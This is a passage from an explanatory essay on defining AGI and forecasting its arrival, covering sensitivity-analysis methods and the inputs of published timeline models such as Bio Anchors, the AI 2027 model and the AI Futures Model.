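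AI researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists, even when they are given the same one-sentence definition. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. In this small sample, 22.3% of the researchers answered that AGI already existed and 3.9% that it could never exist.

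Uneven capabilities make Ord's comparison somewhat less apt. His hikers climb a single path, so the mist thickens and then thins for everyone. If AI writes excellent software decades before it can do a plumber's job, the blurred zone could last for decades. A concept that is useful only outside that zone would then be of little use for most of the period planners care about. The comparison works well if the remaining weaknesses disappear quickly.

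The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They argue that no capability threshold will produce sudden effects, so businesses and governments would have nothing in particular to do if a company announced that it had built AGI. They contrast AGI with nuclear weapons, where a test explosion left no doubt that the technology worked. In their view, the effects of AI depend on how people adopt it, and adoption takes decades.

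Uneven progress partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that no capability threshold matters, since abilities that arrive one at a time should affect different industries at different times, with no single date important to all of them. Their argument is weaker for abilities that could have large effects without wide adoption. AI that automates AI research only has to work inside an AI company, and the day it becomes reliable could matter enormously even if outsiders didn't notice. That threshold would be narrower than AGI, so they could be right about AGI and still be wrong about thresholds in general.

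Dan Hendrycks and colleagues responded to the vagueness by trying to measure AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten broad abilities, based on a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, and each counts for 10% of the total. They include mathematics, visual processing and the storage of long-term memories. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored a little under 60%, with almost no points for storing long-term memories.

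Their breakdown shows exactly which abilities a system lacks, but the total can hide a serious gap. A system with perfect scores on nine abilities and no long-term memory would get 90%, yet it would forget everything its user had taught it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The equal weights are also a choice, and an employer who needs an assistant that learns on the job would give memory far more than 10%. The definition excludes physical skill, so a score of 100% would not imply that every occupation could be automated.

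Richard Ngo, a researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, thinks the trouble lies in using probabilities alone. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), he argues that vague claims can be partly true, so they need degrees of truth as well as probabilities. Suppose a forecaster imagines three possible states of AI in 2030, with invented numbers:

| State of AI in 2030 | Probability | How true "AGI exists" would be |
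|---|---|---|
| Excellent at software, poor at learning new jobs | 50% | 0.4 |
| Good at almost all office work | 30% | 0.8 |
| Good at almost everything, including physical work | 20% | 1 |

The expected degree of truth is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.64. A second forecaster, who gives a 64% chance that AGI will clearly exist and a 36% chance that nothing like it will, also gets 0.64. The first forecaster expects something partway to AGI, while the second expects either AGI or nothing like it, so they should prepare differently. Ngo's distinction is useful because an ordinary statement like "64% chance of AGI by 2030" could describe either forecast.

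A defender of ordinary probabilities can reply that the forecaster should replace the vague claim with precise ones and give a probability for each. The three rows of the table already do this, and once she has published them, the degrees of truth add little that a planner can use. A single degree of truth such as 0.8, like a single average, doesn't show which abilities are missing. But making a claim precise can also change what it is about. Metaculus, for example, turned a question about general intelligence into one that depends partly on the number of SAT exams in a training set.

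### One model, two scores

Precise tests can give conflicting answers too. In ARC-AGI-3, an AI system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments as it goes. Humans can solve all of these environments. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* with two scores from the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing the information available to the model as it works.

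If a forecaster had set a threshold of 90%, Astra would have crossed it with one harness and fallen well short with the other. Both scores are valid. The standard harness treats all models alike, so 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with its rivals, while 99.9% is more informative for a customer who wants to know what OpenAI's full system can do. A good definition must therefore specify whether the threshold applies to a model alone or to a model with its supporting software. Even a score of 99.9% would not prove that Astra is AGI, and the ARC Prize Foundation doesn't claim that it is.

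The choice of harness matters less when the question is *when* AI reached a threshold. The best score was about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. A forecaster who required 60% would have got the same month with either harness, and one who required 90% on the standard harness might not have to wait long. As a rough rule:

Difference in dates ≈ distance between the thresholds ÷ speed of progress between them

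This explains why definitions affect some forecasts much more than others. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's medians for an automated coder and for AI that matches top experts were only about a year apart, and Lifland's were about three years apart, because both expect AI to speed up its own development. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey put 56 years between AI that can do every task and AI that can do every occupation. If progress is rapid near human level, the exact definition of a capability matters fairly little. It still matters whether the target is a capability or a changed society, since laws and habits may not speed up along with the technology.

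### Better ways to set the target

The simplest remedy is to forecast several thresholds. With separate dates for automating software engineering, remote work and physical work, readers could use the one that matters to them and see whether two forecasters disagree about AI in general or only about robotics. However, each threshold needs its own precise criteria, and tests like those on Metaculus can become obsolete or stop measuring the intended ability before the question is resolved.

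Thresholds defined by consequences, like Ord's, cope better with uneven capabilities. If AI has doubled the rate of technological progress, it doesn't matter which human skills it still lacks. But consequences are often hard to measure. Economists could argue for years about whether the rate had doubled and how much of the increase came from AI, and nobody can safely test whether a system could take over the world. Consequences also come late. A government that waited for half its population to become unemployable would have missed its chance to prepare, so it would need capability thresholds as early warnings. Ord's three examples could also happen decades apart, so a forecaster using them should choose one or give a date for each.

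Forecasters should also report the spread between definitions separately from their uncertainty about any one definition. For the 2024 survey, they would publish 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation side by side, each with its own interval. Combining them into one curve, as Adamczewski did with the 2023 answers, makes sense if the two questions describe the same event and the gap between the answers is only noise from the wording. If respondents had different events in mind, the combined curve doesn't give the date of either one. Nobody knows which is true of the AI Impacts surveys. A future survey could find out by asking the same people both questions, then asking those who gave a later date for occupations which occupation they thought machines still couldn't do once they could do every task.

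## How does a sensitivity analysis work?

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when its inputs or assumptions change. A forecaster who is unsure how to define AGI is usually also unsure how fast AI will improve, and sensitivity analysis can show which of the two affects her predicted date more. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain the result is without tracing the causes, and recommends doing both. Knowing that one input causes 90% of the spread in a forecast is of little use without knowing whether the spread is a month or a century.

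### A model with two uncertain inputs

A very simple timeline model is enough to show the main methods. It assumes that the time horizon of the best AI system keeps doubling at a fixed rate until it reaches a target:

Time to threshold = log₂(target ÷ present horizon) × doubling time

The logarithm is the number of doublings that remain. Going from 16 hours to 128 hours, for example, takes three doublings, or 300 days if each takes 100 days.

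Every calculation below uses 16 hours as the present horizon. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the true figure was 32 hours, every wait below is too long by one doubling time.

The target takes three values:

- 167 hours is about a month of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, used this target partly because new employees often start to be useful after about a month.
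- 2,000 hours is about a year of human work.
- 250,000 hours is about 125 years of human work, such as a project that takes 25 people five years.

The doubling time also takes three values. In January 2026 METR fitted trends that began in three different years:

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

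The shortest doubling time is the best guide if the recent pace continues. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that it won't, because growth will probably slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The doubling time also depends on the choice of test tasks. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, its doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because its time horizon estimates went down for older models and up for recent ones.

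These inputs illustrate the method, and the results are not a forecast. Nobody knows which target corresponds to transformative AI or whether the doublings will continue at a steady rate.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method starts from a central case and changes one input while holding the others still. With a target of 2,000 hours and a doubling time of 131 days, the model needs 6.97 doublings, which take 2.5 years. There are four ways to change one input:

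| Change from the central case | Time to threshold |
|---|---|
| Target of 167 hours | 1.2 years |
| Target of 250,000 hours | 5.0 years |
| Doubling time of 89 days | 1.7 years |
| Doubling time of 196 days | 3.7 years |

Changing the target moves the result by 3.8 years and changing the doubling time moves it by 2.0 years, so the target seems to matter about twice as much. Modellers like this method because they always know which input caused a change. Saltelli and colleagues add that a complicated model is less likely to crash when only one input changes at a time.

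However, the answer depends on the central case. The same change in doubling time would have moved the result by only 1.0 year if the analyst had started with a target of 167 hours, and by 4.1 years if she had started with 250,000 hours.

The method also leaves most combinations of inputs untried. Saltelli and Annoni (2010) show this geometrically in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. If a model has three inputs, their possible values form a cube with the central case in the middle. An analyst who moves along one axis at a time can reach the middle of each face, but never a corner. Every point she tries lies within a sphere that just touches the faces, and this sphere fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the equivalent cube, so she leaves more than 99.75% of the combinations untried.

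The unexplored combinations matter only if their results differ from what the single changes would suggest. In a linear model they don't, and Saltelli and colleagues accept that changing one input at a time is adequate there. But when they reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields, they found few models that were clearly linear. About a third of the papers changed one input at a time in their sensitivity analysis, including 57 whose models were clearly nonlinear.

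### Joint scenarios and interaction

The time-horizon model multiplies its inputs, so it isn't linear. It is small enough to try every combination:

| Target | Doubling in 89 days | Doubling in 131 days | Doubling in 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 0.8 years | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |
| 2,000 hours | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 250,000 hours | 3.4 years | 5.0 years | 7.5 years |

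The results range from 0.8 to 7.5 years, compared with 1.2 to 5.0 years when changing one input at a time. The lowest and highest results are in corners of the table, where both inputs have changed.

Two inputs interact when the effect of changing both differs from the sum of their separate effects. Starting from the central case, raising the target to 250,000 hours adds 2.5 years, and raising the doubling time to 196 days adds 1.2 years. If the effects added up, changing both would give a total of 6.2 years. The model gives 7.5 years. The extra 1.2 years (after rounding) come from interaction, because slower doubling adds more time when more doublings remain.

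Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten inputs with three values each give 59,049 cases. Analysts can instead pick a few joint scenarios, such as "fast progress, easy target" and "slow progress, hard target". These are easy to explain to a planner, but they don't show how likely each result is, and an analyst can easily leave out an awkward scenario.

### Monte Carlo sampling

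To run a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst first chooses a probability distribution for each input. Suppose the number of remaining doublings is equally likely to be anywhere from 3.4 to 13.9, which covers the same targets as before, and the doubling time is spread evenly between 89 and 196 days on a logarithmic scale. One draw might be 9 doublings of 120 days each, which gives 3.0 years.

After many thousands of draws, the median is about 3.1 years and the 80% interval is about 1.5 to 5.2 years. The interval is much narrower than the full range of 0.8 to 7.5 years because the extremes occur only when both inputs are near the ends of their ranges. It also depends on an assumption that the table doesn't need, about how likely each value is. No data support that assumption here, although the interval looks more authoritative than the table.

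In its 2025 paper, METR used random sampling to test its extrapolation. For each source of noise, such as the limited number of tasks or the variation between runs, METR randomly altered the data 10,000 times and recalculated when AI would reach a horizon of 167 hours. The resulting 80% interval ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030, with a central estimate of mid-2029. When METR used only the 2024–2025 trend, about half the probability fell in late 2026 or 2027. Changing the starting year therefore moved the date by about as much as the width of the interval. However, METR had little confidence in the shorter trend because it was based on only seven models.

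### Variance shares

An analyst can use the same random draws to find out how much each input contributes to the spread, usually measured as the variance. A variance share, or Sobol index, is the fraction of that variance due to one input.

Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, explain the idea by asking how much the variance would fall if we learned the true value of an input. We don't know the true value in advance, so we take the average fall over all its possible values. If *Y* is the result and *Xᵢ* is one input, the **first-order share** is:

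Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) ÷ Var(Y)

To calculate the top line, an analyst holds the input at one value and averages the result over all the other inputs. The analyst then repeats this for each of the input's other values and takes the variance of those averages.

The **total share** also counts every interaction that involves the input:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] ÷ Var(Y)

To calculate Tᵢ, we hold all the other inputs fixed, measure how much the result varies as *Xᵢ* changes, and average this over the possible values of the other inputs. The difference Tᵢ − Sᵢ is the part of the variance that comes from interactions between *Xᵢ* and other inputs.

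The time-horizon model becomes easier to analyse after taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

log(time to threshold) = log(number of doublings) + log(doubling time)

The two parts now add up without any interaction, so their variances add up too. If all nine cases have equal weight, the calculation is short:

| | Values | Natural logarithms | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
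| Number of doublings, set by the target | 3.38, 6.97, 13.93 | 1.22, 1.94, 2.63 | 0.334 | 76% |
| Doubling time in days | 89, 131, 196 | 4.49, 4.88, 5.28 | 0.104 | 24% |
| Time to threshold | All nine cases | | 0.438 | 100% |

The target accounts for about 76% of the variance and the doubling time for about 24%. First-order and total shares are the same here because the two inputs do not interact.

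The interaction reappears when the wait is measured in years instead of on a logarithmic scale. The first-order shares are then 69% for the target and 24% for the doubling time, and the remaining 7% is interaction. The total shares are 76% and 31%, which add up to 107% because both include the interaction. (The 76% appears on both scales by coincidence.) Both scales are valid, but logarithms measure errors as ratios, while ordinary years give the longest waits much more influence. Puy and colleagues warn that variance can be a poor measure of uncertainty when the results are very lopsided, which is another reason to use logarithms here.

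For larger models, analysts have to estimate the shares by sampling. A model with ten inputs has 1,023 terms, one for each input and one for every possible group of two or more, so analysts usually report only the first-order and total shares. One way to estimate an input's total share is to draw a complete set of inputs, run the model, redraw only that input and run the model again. The total share is half the average squared change in the result over many such pairs of runs, divided by the variance of the result. A standard design with 1,000 starting draws and ten inputs takes 12,000 runs to estimate both kinds of share for every input.

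An input with a high first-order share is worth researching, because learning its value should narrow the forecast a lot. If an input's total share is near zero, analysts can safely fix it at any plausible value.

Although the target has a 76% share of the variance, how much effort researchers should spend on it depends on what they want to forecast. If they only want to know when AI will manage month-long tasks, the target is 167 hours by definition, and the doubling time accounts for all the remaining variance. The target's larger share may be meaningful if they want to know when AI will automate AI research, because the horizon required for that is unknown.

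### Ranges and correlations

Variance shares also depend on the ranges that the analyst chooses:

| Targets in hours | Doubling times in days | Target's share | Doubling time's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167, 2,000, 250,000 | 89, 131, 196 | 76% | 24% |
| 167, 2,000 | 89, 131, 196 | 56% | 44% |
| 167, 2,000, 250,000 | 107, 131, 161 | 92% | 8% |

The last row uses METR's confidence interval for the trend since 2023, as an analyst might if she were sure 2023 was the right starting year. The equation is the same in every row, but the doubling time's share varies from 8% to 44%. A claim that one input "drives" a forecast therefore means little unless the analyst also publishes and defends the ranges.

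An analyst may also be tempted to narrow the input ranges until the result looks useful. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) treats this as a form of "garbage in, garbage out". It quotes a test from the economist Edward Leamer, who trusts a conclusion only if the range of assumptions is wide enough to be credible and the range of results is narrow enough to be useful. A range of 0.8 to 7.5 years might be narrow enough for a company deciding whether to train its staff in AI safety, but too wide for one choosing the year to open a factory.

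The simple decomposition also requires independent inputs. Suppose the people who set the hardest target also expect the slowest progress, and those who set the easiest expect the fastest. Only three cases remain, with waits of 0.8, 2.5 and 7.5 years. Knowing either the target or the doubling time now reveals the other, so each input has a first-order share of 100%, and the shares add up to a meaningless 200%. If the people who set the hardest target instead expect the fastest progress, and those who set the easiest expect the slowest, the waits are 1.8, 2.5 and 3.4 years. Each input takes the same three values in both examples, but the range of waits shrinks from 6.7 years to 1.6.

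If this model also varied the present horizon, correlation would be a practical problem, because METR estimates the newest system's horizon and the speed of the trend from the same measurements. If METR overestimates the newest system's horizon, its estimate of the doubling time will probably be too short, and both errors bring the date forward. An analyst can handle this by sampling the two inputs jointly and reporting one share for the pair.

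### Causes outside the model

None of these methods can vary a cause that the model omits. Saltelli and colleagues give the example of Yucca Mountain, a proposed store for radioactive waste in the United States. Its safety model combined 286 smaller models and assumed that water seeped through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Investigators then found a chlorine isotope from atmospheric nuclear tests at the depth of the store, which meant that water had got there much faster. The estimate rose to about 3,000 millimetres a year. The modellers had treated the rock as uniform, when a model with cracks would have been more realistic, and sampling more values from their original range would not have revealed this.

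METR acknowledged the same limitation in its 2025 paper. Its two-year interval for month-long tasks left out future changes in the trend and whether the results apply to real work, and METR said that these caused most of its uncertainty. A reader who took the interval as complete would have badly underestimated METR's uncertainty.

The time-horizon model has no input for AI speeding up its own development. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR review of internal data from Anthropic. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that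 METR considered most useful. An analyst could account for the speed-up so far by choosing a shorter doubling time, but any fixed doubling time rules out both further acceleration and a slowdown.

Saltelli and colleagues propose "sensitivity auditing" to look for such gaps. Auditors question a model's purpose and framing as well as its numbers, and they involve people from other disciplines and people affected by the decision. One of their rules is to search for assumptions. In the Netherlands, a government institute had calculated that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 cases of childhood leukaemia a year. Researchers who later examined the calculation found 35 assumptions. The one they ranked as most influential was that power lines cause leukaemia at all, which the ministry had told the institute to assume. The most influential assumptions also tended to have the weakest support.

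A similar search of the time-horizon model would soon find the assumption, which Naam disputes, that a 167-hour horizon on METR's tasks means that AI can do 167-hour projects in an ordinary workplace. An analyst can turn this assumption into an input. For example, if AI needs a benchmark horizon ten times as long to do the same real work, the horizon must double another 3.3 times, which adds between 0.8 and 1.8 years to every wait in the table. Other omissions, such as a law that halts the training of new models, are harder to express as a number of doublings, and an analyst may have to change the equation to include them.

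## Which assumptions drive the published timeline models?

Most published timeline models, like the time-horizon calculation, set a requirement, estimate how fast AI is approaching it, and calculate when AI will meet it. They differ in how they set the requirement and in which causes of progress they include.

| Model | Main inputs | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Anchors (2020) | Computing power needed to train a brain-like AI, budgets, better algorithms | Transformative AI | 2050 |
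| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | The same, plus AI that automates AI research | AGI | 2040 |
| AI 2027 timelines model (April 2025) | METR's time horizons, plus AI that speeds up AI research | Superhuman coder | August 2027 or December 2028 |
| GATE (2025) | A brain-based requirement, plus investment and the wider economy | AGI | 2034 |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | METR's time horizons, computing power, staff, AI that automates AI research | Automated coder | Late 2030 with Lifland's inputs |

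### Models based on the brain

In her Biological Anchors report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI comparable to a human brain, and when a developer could afford it. She accounted for better algorithms by using "effective compute". An algorithm that trains the same AI with half the computing power doubles the effective compute of every chip. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the report's median forecast as 2050, though other reviews quote dates up to 2053.

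The forecast date for transformative AI depends on how much effective compute it requires and how fast effective compute grows each year. Forecasters disagree about which of these estimates made Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 review by John Crox, who found that she had underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that she got the requirement seriously wrong, and that estimating it was the hard part. The error in growth is better established, because analysts now have five years of data on growth, whereas nobody can measure the requirement until an AI meets it.

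Tom Davidson kept the brain-based requirement and added AI that automates AI research one task at a time. His most distinctive input was the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of the tasks and AI that can do all of them. Crox found that Davidson had also underestimated the growth of effective compute. AI Futures Project reports that, with newer data on computing power and algorithms, Davidson's model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s instead of 2040. Correcting inputs that could later be measured therefore moved the median about ten years earlier.

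### The AI 2027 timelines model

The model behind *AI 2027* used two methods to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The first method extended METR's time-horizon trend until it reached the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. With Lifland's inputs, this gave a median of August 2027. The second started from the date when AI would master RE-Bench, a METR test of research engineering, and added time for the remaining gaps between the test and real work. It gave December 2028.

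The time-horizon method had five main inputs:

- **Present horizon:** 15 minutes at an 80% success rate.
- **Present doubling time:** 4.5 months.
- **Required horizon:** 10 years of human work for Lifland, and 1.5 months for his co-author Nikola Jurkovic.
- **Shape of the trend:** whether each doubling takes as long as the one before.
- **Research speed-up:** how much faster AI research goes because AI helps with it, from about 1.1 times at the start to 8.5 times (Lifland's figure) when the superhuman coder arrives.

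The shape of the trend turned out to be very important. In an exponential trend, every doubling takes equally long. In a superexponential trend, each doubling is easier than the last. The group gave 45% of the weight to a superexponential trend in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, leaving aside the research speed-up. If the first doubling takes *t* months and each later one takes *d* times as long as its predecessor, then:

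Time for *n* doublings = t × (1 − dⁿ) ÷ (1 − d)

With *d* = 0.9, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as the number of doublings grows, so the total never exceeds t ÷ (1 − d), which is 45 months. The model's time horizon becomes infinite at 45 months.

| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Doublings | Wait if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Wait if each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months of work | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
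| 15 minutes | 10 years of work | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months of work | 45.8 | 206 months | 45 months |

Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates of the required horizon differ by a factor of 80. That difference changes the forecast by 28 months under the exponential trend, but by only 8 months under the superexponential one.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a critique of the model. One of its main points was that *t* and *d* alone fix the date of the infinite horizon. Even with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the model would still predict a superhuman coder within 45 months. A reader tried that starting horizon in the published code, which also included exponential runs, and found that the most likely date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The original model also set *d* to 0.9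 in every superexponential simulation, so its error bars did not reflect uncertainty about *d*.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI improves, they must have been harder when AI was worse. On this view, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its next doubling, and an infinite horizon would be far away.

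This is a good answer to the puzzle about nanoseconds, but *d* is still just as important. With a present doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 22.5 months if *d* is 0.8 and after 90 months if *d* is 0.95. A forecaster therefore needs a good reason for choosing one value over another.

AI Futures Project gives two arguments for superexponential growth in AI time horizons. The first is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which a steady exponential trend never reaches, so the trend must eventually speed up. The second is that long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from a horizon of 1,000 years to 2,000 should require less new learning than going from one minute to two.

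These arguments show that the trend will bend more convincingly than they show when. The trend could stay close to exponential until AI has a horizon of a century, far longer than Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needs. AI Futures Project accepts that this is conceivable but expects the bend to show earlier. Longer tasks may also be harder to learn, as titotal pointed out, because AI systems learn from examples and there are far more worked examples of short tasks than of year-long ones.

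Lifland tried to estimate *d* from his own experience of programming, without looking at what his answers implied. He got about 0.93 by comparing tasks of a few hours with tasks of a few weeks, and about 0.7 by comparing weeks with years. If the doubling time is 5.5 months, close to his estimate in late 2025, and effective compute grows steadily, the infinite horizon is 79 months away with *d* at 0.93 and 18 months away with *d* at 0.7. He settled on a median of 0.92 for the next model, partly because 0.7 fitted the past badly.

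### How well the curve fits the past

The record of past time horizons is too short to establish whether growth is superexponential. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's data. Both fitted closely, but one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. AI Futures Project agreed that many lines fit the data. It still concluded that it should have given superexponential growth more than 45% of the weight, because it relied more on the conceptual arguments than on the data.

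When titotal ran the model backwards in time, its superexponential curve matched the earlier horizons poorly. Much of the mismatch came from a bug in the research speed-up. The code interpolated from 1.1 to 8.5 by equal ratios, which gave √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06 at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to apply this method only to the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. The bug greatly overstated AI's help in the middle years. In the backwards run, it also produced speed-ups below 1, which would mean that AI tools had once slowed researchers down.

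Fixing this bug moved the median forecast later by nine months. It also made the superexponential curve fit past results much better and the exponential curve fit the earliest results worse. AI Futures Project admits that the superexponential curve's good fit was largely luck, since nobody had tested it before publication. Because the measurements are also few and noisy, the fit adds little to the case for that curve.

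The group paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Together, the corrections, including a few small ones of the group's own, moved the median of the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group argues that 30% still makes 2027 a serious possibility, and that a flawed model is better than intuition alone. That is a fair defence of building models, but the original 55% was much too high by the group's own later standards, and readers could not see that from its error bars.

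The other method relied even more on judgement. Its documentation showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulations used dates that the forecasters had chosen after adjusting the curve's result, so a reader could easily have mistaken their opinions for an extrapolation. The forecasters also had to guess the highest score AI would reach, because a curve fitted freely to the data levelled off at 0.5. They reasonably rejected that limit, since METR's own reference solutions score 1.0.

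In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. The finished model is therefore better understood as a check on whether 2027 was plausible than as the source of the date.

### Why the next model gave a later date

The AI Futures Model replaced the AI 2027 model in December 2025. It uses METR's time-horizon trend and a required horizon to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs, then simulates how the leading AI company reaches that level. More computing power and more researchers produce better software, which raises effective compute, and the resulting AI helps the researchers. Growth can slow if chips, money or staff become scarce.

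With every input at Lifland's median, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 on a superexponential trend, or September 2028 on an exponential one. The new model predicted December 2031. That is a delay of between three and five years, and AI Futures Project broke down the larger figure:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI gives less help to AI research before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
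| New estimates for the time-horizon trend and other inputs | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | 1 year |

The two-year item had two causes. First, the old model left out diminishing returns. It assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, but good ideas usually become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Second, the model overestimated how useful AI would be on the way to a superhuman coder. About half of that overestimate came from the bug, and the rest came from the method chosen to fill in the middle years.

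Slower progress than expected on METR's 80% time horizon explains only about 0.6 years of the delay. Most of the rest came from revising the model itself, a clear case of structural uncertainty.

The new model's forecast also still depends on the shape of the trend. When Kokotajlo replaced his superexponential trend with an exponential one and changed nothing else, the forecast date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, to match the recent pace, the date became 2030. He wasn't sure he should have kept the required horizon the same, because someone who believes in an exponential trend may also interpret long horizons differently.

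### Why the 2026 updates moved it earlier

By April 2026, METR had revised its measurements and tested several new models, and progress looked faster. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

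Cutting the required horizon from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, which would take about six months at his new pace, so the cut probably explains no more than a third of the change. Opus 4.6 affected his forecast twice, since it was also one of the new points on METR's trend. This isn't necessarily double counting, because a system's measured horizon and its usefulness at that horizon are different pieces of evidence. But METR measured the horizon with a set of tasks, while the new requirement came from one person's impression of a product.

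Two inputs account for almost all of the difference between Lifland's date and Kokotajlo's earlier one. Lifland showed this using the model's website, where anyone can change the inputs. He started with Kokotajlo's median inputs, which gave June 2028. Changing the doubling time from 4 months to 4.5 moved the date to October 2028. Raising the required horizon from 1 year to his own estimate of 125 years moved it to December 2029, within a month of the date from Lifland's own inputs.

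Raising the required horizon 125-fold delayed the forecast by only 14 months. That increase is seven doublings, which would take 31 months at a steady 4.5 months each. They take less time in the model because it assumes that each doubling is easier than the last and that AI is speeding up research by then. Without either assumption, the delay would be more than twice as long.

By August, AI Futures Project was openly unhappy with time horizons. It wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It added two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the group prefers, uses "coding uplift", meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

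Months to wait = log₂[(required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)] × doubling time

Kokotajlo's inputs were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. They give a wait of 21 months from August 2026, or roughly May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows where the weak point is:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Wait |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Required uplift of 32, the full model's median | 25 months |
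| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from surveys of Anthropic's staff | 15 months |
| Present uplift of 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 months |
| Present uplift of 1.04, the low end of a METR study | 44 months |

The required level now matters much less than it did with time horizons, as the group intended. The largest uncertainty is now how much AI currently helps engineers. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to join METR's study. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate the benefit. This uncertainty is easier to reduce, since a company could measure the benefit to its engineers in a careful experiment this year, whereas no experiment can yet find the time horizon of the first automated coder.

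### After coding is automated

The date of AGI also depends on how quickly AI improves once it can do all the coding. In the AI Futures Model, the most important input for this stage is how fast AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing good research directions and learning from experiments. In April 2026 Kokotajlo set this input at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1. Using Lifland's value in Kokotajlo's version of the model increased the time between an automated coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

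The AI 2027 model assumed that, with AI doing all the research, each doubling of the research speed-up would take only about 70% as long as the one before. With the median inputs of December 2025, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only taste improves. This result is very uncertain. In 38% of simulations the doublings get faster, which can produce an explosive rise in ability. Lifland raised his value to 2.3 in August after a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research suggested that AI was acquiring taste faster than he had thought. The group also added a delay it had overlooked, the time needed to retrain a model before it can benefit from a new algorithm. This delay makes very fast progress less likely.

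### Adding the economy

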